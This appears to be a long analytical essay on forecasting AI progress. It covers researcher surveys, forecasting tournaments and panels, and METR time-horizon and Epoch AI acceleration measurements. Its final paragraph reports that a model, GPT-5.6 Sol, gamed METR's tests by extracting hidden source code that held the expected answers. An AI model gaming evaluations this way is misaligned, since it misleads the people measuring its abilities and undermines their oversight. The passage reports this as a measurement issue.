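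All these estimates use data from years in which people did nearly all the research. The data are useful for estimating how quickly ideas get harder to find, as long as the next improvements resemble the last ones. They are much less informative about σ. Between 2014 and 2024, companies gave each researcher more and more computing power. In a software explosion, that ratio would fall, because AI labour would multiply while the number of chips stayed the same. Two formulas that fit the past equally well could therefore give opposite predictions for a software explosion.

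*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates the risk. To model technological progress in general, MacAskill and Moorhouse give cognitive labour a weight of 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70% of American spending on research and development. They use the formula for σ = 1, in which that weight stays the same however abundant labour becomes. If σ were 0.5, the weight would fall as labour became more abundant. In the example above, where labour grows a hundredfold, a 1% increase in labour would raise research effort by 0.5% at the start but by only 0.01% at the end. Even a perfect measure of today's spending share could therefore be the wrong weight for a world with abundant AI researchers.

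Tadepalli's approach partly avoids the problem. It starts from how fast the share of automated tasks is growing, which researchers can track before automation is complete, rather than from a world in which AI already does everything. But it assumes that the relation between progress and automation stays constant through the last few tasks, which matter most.

Partial automation should provide better evidence. AI companies already report that AI speeds up their research, although Tadepalli notes that each reports different statistics. To estimate r, they would also need to record how much research effort goes in and how much more efficient their software becomes. To estimate σ, a company could give some teams many more AI researchers but no extra computing power for experiments, and see whether their progress kept rising or levelled off.

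## Surveys and tournaments checked against events

Models such as Davidson's turn a few explicit assumptions into a date. Surveys and tournaments instead ask many people for dates and probabilities and combine the answers, whatever their reasoning. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how accurately people predict, ran a large tournament in 2022 and has questioned a standing panel since 2025. By late 2026, enough of the questions had been settled to compare the answers with what happened.

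### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts sends its surveys to people who have recently published at leading AI venues. It used two venues for the first two surveys and has used six since 2023. For its best-known forecasts, it asks some respondents, chosen at random, when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asks others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

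| Survey | Respondents | Every task, 50% date | Every occupation, 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | More than 60 years later |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The sample sizes come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and most of the dates up to 2023 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The latest survey took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the survey's results and its response rate, 10% of the 19,874 addresses contacted.

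In 2023 the response rate was 15%. A low rate distorts the dates only if the people who answer expect something different from those who don't. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods says that the invitations kept the topic vague, that many respondents were paid, and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. It also reports that people who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond, and that they expected machines to outdo people at every task 11 years earlier than the others. A more complete sample would therefore probably have given a slightly earlier date. According to Portfolio, the sample probably also includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws on.

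The answers changed little for years, although *Forecasting AI Progress*, which reports a 2019 survey by another group, found that people who had also answered in 2016 moved their date from 2062 to 2076. Then, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the forecast date for machines being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier.

Expectations for particular tasks changed much less. AI Impacts asked about 32 of the same tasks in both years, and the expected dates moved one year earlier on average, though eleven moved later. The change was small partly because researchers already expected AI to do many of these tasks within about ten years, which left little room for earlier dates. Still, it suggests that the large shift came from a new general impression of AI rather than from revised estimates for each task.

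### How wording moves the date

In 2023, the forecast dates for machines being able to do every task and every occupation were 69 years apart. This is strange, because an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues do not know why they differ. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after respondents had named a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about concrete jobs may have brought obstacles to mind. Respondents may also have pictured physical work for one question and not the other.

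A smaller change in the form of the question also mattered. Half of the respondents named the number of years until the chance would be 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half received a set of years and gave a probability for each. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the median raw answers for every task in the 2023 survey:

| Respondents received | Median answers |
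|---|---|
| Probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% | 5, 20 and 50 years |
| Periods of 10, 20 and 40 years | 10%, 30% and 50% |

The first group gave machines that outdo people at everything a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, and the second group gave them the same chance within 40. AI Impacts fitted curves to the answers and combined them for each form, which gave 17 years (2040) for the first and 34 years (2057) for the second. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so AI Impacts weights them equally. Its published date of 2047 therefore combines the answers of two groups that differed only in the form they filled in.

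Estimates of small probabilities can be far more sensitive to how a question is asked. In a survey of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. Many respondents probably have no settled number in mind and form one from cues in the question.

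AI Impacts has kept its wording almost unchanged, so these effects distort the forecast dates more than the changes between surveys. In 2023, even the question form that produces later dates gave 34 years, less than the 37 years that both forms combined gave in 2022. Researchers really had come to expect an earlier date, even if the 2047 estimate itself is not very reliable.

### Turning answers into one curve

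Each researcher gave three combinations of a year and a probability. To get one forecast for the group, an analyst has to fit a curve to each person's three points and then combine thousands of curves. Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 survey to see how much these steps affect the forecast.

AI Impacts merged the curves by taking the mean probability for each year. The median is another reasonable choice, and it gives a different picture when opinions are far apart. Take three invented experts:

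| Arrival by | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 1% | 5% | 60% | 22% | 5% |
| 2050 | 5% | 55% | 95% | 52% | 55% |
| 2080 | 30% | 95% | 99% | 75% | 95% |

One expert who is confident that AI will arrive soon raises the group's mean probability for the early years, and one doubter lowers it for the later years. These outliers have little effect on the median, so it starts lower and ends higher than the mean, making the group look surer of the timing.

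Averaging the years themselves would not give a useful estimate, because a few respondents gave enormous numbers. The mean answer for a 50% chance of automating every occupation was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70.

Adamczewski also found fault with the gamma curve that AI Impacts fitted to each person's answers. It has only two adjustable numbers and can't always pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve turned this into 99.98%. Over the whole sample such errors mattered little, and replacing the curve hardly changed the result. Combining the questions about tasks and occupations changed it a great deal:

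| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, earlier method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, earlier method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The middle date for occupations differs slightly from the published 2116.)

The same answers therefore support a headline date of either 2047 or 2073. Adamczewski doesn't insist on 2073, and has very low confidence that the median improves on the mean. Combining the questions is also debatable. An average makes sense if respondents thought the questions described the same event, but if they had two different events in mind, the combined date describes neither. Adamczewski's firmer advice is to show how much the experts disagree, which a single date hides. A quarter of them put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put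 it above 60%.

### The mathematics forecasts

The surveys can't yet be scored on their main question, but they contain forecasts for particular achievements. In 2023, researchers expected AI to be able to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals in 22 years, and to solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median for solving such a problem was about 2054 in the December 2024 survey.

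In September 2026, about 28 years before that median, OpenAI published an AI system's computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

The forecast was inconsistent with the rest of the survey from the start. As a group, the same researchers expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2042, twelve years before they expected AI to solve the famous mathematical problem. If mathematics is one of those tasks, that order is hardly possible. Different people answered the two questions, and some may have thought that machines could surpass working mathematicians without solving a problem that hard. But in the year before the December 2024 survey, the general date moved five years earlier while the date for the mathematical problem moved a few years later, and it's difficult to find a view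 of AI that would justify both changes.

The researchers' median was 2054, but a wide distribution around that date still gives some probability to 2026, and early dates sometimes happen. Todd, a writer on AI who had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, made a forecast that is easier to score because it had a deadline. He gave a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by December 2027. The Brier score for that forecast is 0.93² ≈ 0.86, worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have received.

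Todd gives two reasons for the error. AI improved faster than expected on difficult problems with known answers, and the step from those problems to new discoveries was smaller than expected. The second is more instructive for forecasters. Many people had assumed that test scores were a poor guide to original work, and no amount of test-score data could have shown them how large the gap was.

### The tournament of 2022

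A survey respondent spends perhaps fifteen minutes on the questions and gains nothing from being right. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, gave participants months and rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. They included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the subjects of those 38 questions as AI progress, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture.

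The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated AI progress, with models scoring higher than either group had expected on tests of competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts. But participants overestimated progress in making green hydrogen cheaper and removing carbon dioxide from the air.

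The forecasts were most clearly wrong about the International Mathematical Olympiad, which Christiano and Yudkowsky had also bet on. The median superforecaster expected AI to win gold in 2035 and the median expert in 2030. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

Those two forecasts have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, which makes the experts look only slightly better. But the experts had given the outcome almost four times the probability, so anyone who had been undecided between the groups should now favour the experts' view of AI mathematics by nearly four to one. This is only one question, though, and on the full set of 38 the experts had no clear lead.

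The institute wanted to know whether accurate short-term forecasters share a view of the long-term danger. If they did, their opinion could carry extra weight on questions that nobody can score for decades. The institute found no clear relation between a participant's short-term accuracy and their estimate of long-term risk. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median expert put it at 3%.

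This may mean that the two kinds of judgement are separate. Someone can correctly predict rapid progress on mathematics tests and still be wrong about whether companies will keep control of their systems. But 38 questions, only some of them about AI, is a small sample, and many participants had similar scores, so a weak relation could have gone undetected.

### A standing panel

The institute's next project follows the same people over time. Its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes a plan to map the views of computer scientists, economists, other experts, superforecasters and the public. Panelists answer new questions every month. Many of these questions have deadlines within a year or two, so the panel's record is already long enough to examine.

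In late 2025, panelists forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, matching the median expert's forecast for the end of 2030.

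The size of this surprise is uncertain because the test was very short. A commenter on the institute's report pointed out that the section had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while each of the best earlier models had solved one. With so few problems, GPT-5.2's underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 58%. Todd gives a higher best score, 53% by the end of 2025. The experts' forecasts were too low on any of these figures.

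The result is clearer for FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and forecast that AI would solve 32% of the problems by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most panelists expected less. AI had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

The panel came closer on METR's time horizon, which the question set at an 80% success rate instead of the usual 50%. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panelists forecast its value at the end of the year. It started at 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already above the public's median for December and close to the other two. Todd had predicted about 6 hours, with a range of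 5 to 9, and in October still considered that on track.

The experts' answers also seem inconsistent with one another. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives even odds that the horizon will reach 8 hours by 2030. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the rest of 2026 would mean a doubling time of about seven months, while growth from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours at the end of 2030 would mean one of more than three years. A few panelists may have expected a sharp slowdown, but the two medians need not come from the same person, and one question asked for a length while the other asked for a date. AI Impacts found the same kind of discrepancy when it switched between asking for years and asking for probabilities.

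Panelists change their minds, but slowly. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

One of the panel's early questions caused a dispute about what the answers meant. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, then predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each one at that time as the best match for reality. On average, experts expected 23% of the panel to choose rapid progress, and the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

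Critics objected in November 2025 that a share of votes is not a probability. A poll analyst who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. Suppose a panelist believes there is a 40% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, the panelist expects 60% of colleagues to choose that description, and otherwise 10%. The expected share is then:

0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%

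The panelist answers 30% while believing 40%. The two numbers match only if the panel is certain to be unanimous and everyone reports an expected share. A panelist who reported the most likely share instead would have answered 10%.

A white paper co-author defended the format, arguing that events like "rapid progress" have no official measurement, so a later vote lets the institute score answers and reward accurate ones. That is a fair reason to ask the question, but it doesn't make the answer a probability. By early December the institute had changed its report to describe the results as the share of panelists that experts expected to choose each scenario.

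The critics also complained that anyone who expected less progress than the "slow" scenario described had to choose it anyway, a problem that rewording could not fix. That scenario included AI that could handle about half of freelance programming jobs of around eight hours, and robots that could make coffee in some modern homes. The same author, who was not giving the institute's official position, replied that the instruction to pick the best match covered such views, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already been achieved. People evidently disagreed about what AI could do in 2025 as well as what it would do in 2030, and the question could not separate the two disagreements.

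### AGI in 2050, on a condition

The panel's spring 2026 question on AGI uses a vote more carefully. It defines AGI as a commercial system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile of every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. A probability is the right kind of answer because the outcome is yes or no.

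The median expert gave a probability of 80%. If it does happen, experts put the median date at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The Forecasting Research Institute summarizes this as a median forecast of AGI by 2050, but that date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Without the assumption, the experts' probability of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 50% = 40%. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, halfway between the 50% and 75% points. A straight line between those points gives a date of about 2057. This figure is rough because it treats the medians as if they were one person's beliefs, but it shows that removing the assumption moves the median date several years later.

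The panel's date also looks late beside the AI Impacts survey, in which researchers expected machines to outdo people at every task, including physical ones, by 2042. The panel answered a year and a half later, after much further progress, yet gave a later date for a milestone that excludes physical work. However, the panel includes economists and policy researchers, and its definition requires a product on sale and the agreement of a majority. These differences could add years to its date. Comparing each survey with its own earlier rounds is therefore a better way to tell whether experts' timelines are getting shorter.

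### Misses in both directions, and forecasts that held

Todd's scoring in October 2026 goes beyond test scores:

| Forecast | Who made it | Forecast value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most panelists | 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Yearly revenue rate of the leading AI companies, end of 2026 | Todd | $225 billion | Undecided in October, possibly too high |
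| Large effects on GDP and employment by now | Most forecasters, including Todd | None expected | None seen |

According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. The heads of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it. Todd says that what they predicted would happen within six months took six to eighteen months, and suggests adjusting their forecasts accordingly. Of Todd's own formal panel forecasts, three were inside the stated range and two were far too low.

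The economic forecasts were more accurate. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by this point, and they were right. This doesn't show much skill, because forecasting no large change is usually safe. Capabilities arrived earlier than forecast, but their measurable effects on society did not, so someone who had made all their forecasts earlier by the same factor would have been wrong about the economy.

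AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was a sensible response to the uncertainty, but the new trend continued, so several of the forecasts were too low. Todd also misread percentages. On a difficult test, going from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who adds the same number of points each year will guess much too low once scores start to climb.

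### Why ten misses may count as two

Ten forecasts that all proved too low are weaker evidence of bias than ten independent misses would be, because the same models take the mathematics tests, the programming tests and the time horizon tasks, and the same customers pay for those models. If each outcome had a 10% chance and the outcomes were independent, the chance of all ten would be one in ten billion. But if one development, such as the faster pace since 2024, would produce all ten surprises together, the chance of all ten is the chance of that development, which might be 10%.

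Most cases lie between these extremes. Suppose n forecasts are equally uncertain, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Averaging the errors then gives as much information about a general bias as this number of independent forecasts:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasts are worth about 1.8 independent ones (10 ÷ 5.5), and a hundred are worth just under two. More questions about the same models in the same year therefore soon add little, while forecasts from another period or about another part of the process help much more.

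Scoring forecasts before their deadline also overstates how often they were too low. A forecast of a 32% test score by the end of 2026 can be proved too low as early as January, if a model scores higher, but it can't be proved too high until the year is over. Todd scored forecasts for the end of 2026 in October, when some of those that were too low had already failed and those that were too high were still open.

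Even so, the tournament's participants and the panel independently underestimated how well AI would do on tests. The participants made their forecasts in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and the panel made its forecasts in 2025 and 2026, when everyone knew about the earlier errors. This is good evidence that forecasters expected too little of AI on well-defined tasks in both periods, and a forecaster writing now should allow for the same error on similar questions. It gives much less guidance on how many years to take off a date for AGI, because that date depends on work that none of these tests cover.

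### Forecasts more than ten years ahead

Nearly all of the resolved questions looked ahead by three years or less. The AGI dates are decades away, and few people have collected long-range forecasts on any subject in a form that can be scored. Luke Muehlhauser, then at Open Philanthropy, looked for such forecasts in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019). Most of the old forecasts he found were too vague to judge or came without probabilities. He also found it hard to tell which had been difficult, which matters because a forecaster can build an excellent record by predicting what nearly everyone expects. He concluded that we can learn little from past exercises about whether people can forecast ten or more years ahead.

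In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), three researchers and Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the first superforecasters, scored judgements that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. The questions concerned the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy also declined faster with time.

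Experts can therefore know something useful about the distant future, at least on some subjects. But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance. In most years no country acquires nuclear weapons and few borders move, so an expert can start from a low and fairly stable rate of change. AI forecasters have no such rate to start from. The share of FrontierMath problems that AI could solve more than doubled within nine months of 2026, and an AGI forecast for 2050 covers more than twenty further years in which AI may be doing much of the research.

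## The time horizon trend and its change of slope in 2024

The growth of METR's time horizon is the closest thing AI forecasters have to a long, steady rate. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that the model can complete with a given success rate. The record goes back to 2019. Since 2024 the horizon has been doubling about twice as often as before, but forecasters needed more than a year to be confident of the change.

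### From task times to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take people a few seconds, such as picking a shell script out of four file names. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about 9 minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. Greatly speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies takes 8 hours.

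METR gets most of these times by paying professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools that let it act on a computer, then tries each task, usually six times. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results, which one can write as:

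P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes people, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which makes β about 0.86. With that value, a model with a 50% horizon of five hours has an 80% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a 25-hour task. Its chance reaches 99% only when tasks are as short as about a minute and a half. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

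A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, which agents usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and a model's chance of success varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon METR first put at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

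### A faster trend

Kwa and colleagues tested 13 leading models released since 2019 and found that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months. They suspected that growth had sped up in 2024. The revised suite of 228 tasks that METR (2026) released in January strengthened this suspicion.

| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, revised suite |
|---|---|---|
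| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(The revised figure since 2019 reuses old measurements for the earliest models.)

Some of the apparent speed-up came from METR's revision of its tasks. It lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. But growth since 2024 is much faster than the long-run rate on both the old and new tasks.

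| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |

The last row comes from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the others come from METR's January release. METR corrected a mistake in its analysis that March, and its later figure for Opus 4.5 is 4.9 hours.

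METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), uses a suite that includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is still doubling about every 3.6 months.

### From two days' work to a year's

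METR considers measurements above 16 hours, or two working days, unreliable on the January suite, so 16 hours is a convenient place to start an extrapolation. A work-year, about 2,000 hours, is 125 times as long, or just under seven doublings.

| Doubling time | Time from 16 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 49 months |
| 131 days | 30 months |
| 105 days | 24 months |
| 89 days | 20 months |
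| 105 days at first, then 10% less each time | 18 months |

The starting point is also uncertain. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, or 3.7 doublings. At 105 days per doubling, that range shifts the forecast date by 13 months.

The change of slope has made one extrapolation look slow. Kwa and colleagues expected the horizon to reach one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. If it doubles every 105 days from 12 hours in February 2026, it would reach that length in spring 2027.

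The horizon length that would correspond to replacing an AI researcher is much less clear. A 2,000-hour horizon would mean an even chance of completing a well-specified project that takes a person a working year. A company that can easily check results can run several copies of the model and keep one that succeeds, but otherwise it needs a much more reliable model.

The person in the comparison is also new to the project. On problems in METR's own software, contractors who were new to it took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's staff. At that ratio, an insider could do a contractor's 2,000 hours of work in only 110 to 400 hours, though a newcomer would probably catch up over a year.

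The threshold could be well below a work-year if people can divide research into shorter pieces and delegate them to AI. It could also be infinite. A good researcher can keep a project going for years by noticing mistakes and changing course, and an AI that did this as well as people might succeed at least half the time on tasks of any length. But people fail at hard tasks too. In the largest batch of METR's timed attempts, only 286 of 558 succeeded. The definition of the time horizon does not determine the threshold, so a forecaster has to choose it by judgement, as the AI Futures Project does in its model.

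### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

A change in one group's task suite is weak evidence about AI in general. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, therefore looked for a change of slope on four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon
- an index built from several mathematics tests
- an index built from WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code

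None of these scales is guaranteed to have equal units, but a break that appears on several of them is harder to dismiss as an artefact of one. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each, where y is the score and t is time:

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant progress |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A possible jump and a new rate |
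| Piecewise line | One line, with a bend if the data justify it | At most one change of rate |
| Line with a logarithm | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | A constant percentage increase in the rate |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinity on a definite date |

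A straight line through the logarithm of METR's time horizon means that the horizon in minutes grows exponentially. If the logarithm itself grows exponentially, the doubling time keeps shrinking.

More flexible curves nearly always fit past data better, so Epoch AI compared curves by how well they predicted later data. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors over the next six months, then added one more observation and did the same again. For METR's time horizon, the first round used data up to January 2024. Epoch AI decided beforehand that the six-month predictions would be its main test, and it also checked predictions for the next model and for three, nine and twelve months ahead.

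The paper also prepared the data in four ways, because the choice of models can create a trend. One version used only record-setting models, and another used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two tracked the best available score day by day, one in steps and one with straight lines between records, so that a busier release schedule wouldn't look like faster progress. Finally, the paper dropped observations to see whether the ranking of the curves changed.

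Progress had clearly sped up since 2023 on three of the four measures, however Epoch AI prepared the data. Separate trends for reasoning models and other models gave the best overall fit. Reasoning models started above the level the earlier trend predicted, then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The break was therefore both a jump and a structural change, a combination Grace found in nearly all past technologies whose growth rate changed sharply.

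The cause of the change in slope is harder to identify. Within a few months, developers began to use more computation when models answer questions, relied more on reinforcement learning and trained models to write out their reasoning. The fit can't separate the effects of these changes.

WeirdML was the exception, because a single line predicted its scores best. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on training models for such conditions. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models, so Epoch AI might have missed a change of slope. Progress on WeirdML was still fast. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts the scores into task lengths and finds that they doubled every 4.8 months from June 2023 to February 2026, with an interval from 3.8 to 5.8 months. It estimates a time horizon of about 38 hours for Opus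 4.6, three times METR's estimate.

The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works especially well. Epoch AI warns that progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

### Several growth laws fit

Epoch AI found an acceleration but could not determine what kind. On each individual measure, several accelerating curves predicted about as well as the reasoning split, but they give very different forecasts. Suppose the horizon is now 16 hours and has recently been doubling every 3.5 months.

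| What happens next | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth returns to a doubling every 7 months | 29 hours | 52 hours | 172 hours |
| The doubling time stays at 3.5 months | 52 hours | 172 hours | 1,850 hours |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 55 hours | 253 hours | 32,400 hours |

The last two rows differ by only 5% after six months, far less than the error in measuring one model, but by a factor of 17 after two years. A six-month test can therefore show that progress has accelerated, but it does not reliably show whether the acceleration will continue. Longer tests would be better, but the first reasoning models were only about a year and a half old when Epoch AI ran its analysis.

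### Detecting a break while it happens

If the doubling time fell from seven months to three and a half, with no jump, the horizon would be 10% above the old trend after one month, twice the old trend after seven months and four times after fourteen. The upper end of METR's interval for Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate, so a single model measured with that much uncertainty would not clearly stand out from the old trend for about eight months.

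The growth trend across a series of models can be estimated more precisely than any one model's horizon, especially since all the models are tested on the same tasks. If METR has overestimated how long those tasks take people, every model's horizon is too long, but the growth rate hardly changes. METR's doubling time of 131 days since 2023 has an interval of 107 to 161 days, which is proportionally much narrower than the interval for any of the horizons above.

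Forecasters still misread the trend at the time. METR's 2025 paper found that steady exponential growth fitted the data much better than a hyperbola, but the data ended in March 2025, about six months after the first reasoning models appeared. In August, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported METR's result for GPT-5, an 80% horizon of 25 minutes against a previous best of 20. A commenter called this strong evidence against the accelerating curve in *AI 2027*, which put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of the year. The commenter was right about that curve, since the horizon was still about 1.5 hours in April 2026. But the slope had already changed, so the GPT-5 result did not show that the old seven-month doubling trend was intact.

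Epoch AI's method would not have removed the difficulty. Its test fits each curve without the later data, but the person choosing which curves to try has already seen that data. By 2026 forecasters knew that reasoning models mattered, so a curve that separated them from other models was an obvious candidate. A forecaster in mid-2024 would have had no reason to include it. Until there is enough evidence to choose between the old trend and the new one, the best available approach is to keep both in the forecast and shift weight between them as each model arrives. That produces a wide distribution, and a halfway figure of the kind Todd often chose will usually be too high or too low.

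Looking only at public models can hide a further change in the trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi notes that someone who does this could see one step up at Anthropic's Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at the same rate. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.) Zvi thinks that reading is untenable once models that Anthropic had not released are included. Outside forecasters usually get data on unreleased models late, if at all.

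### Running out of long tasks

To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails. The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, which left little evidence for an upper bound on its horizon. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as insisting that it was no exaggeration to call the result "extremely noisy". METR's winter *Progress Report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

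Cheating also makes time horizons uncertain. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it sometimes exploited the test instead of doing the task. In one case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. R&D World reports that leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, since the model might have managed the task honestly, and counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do.

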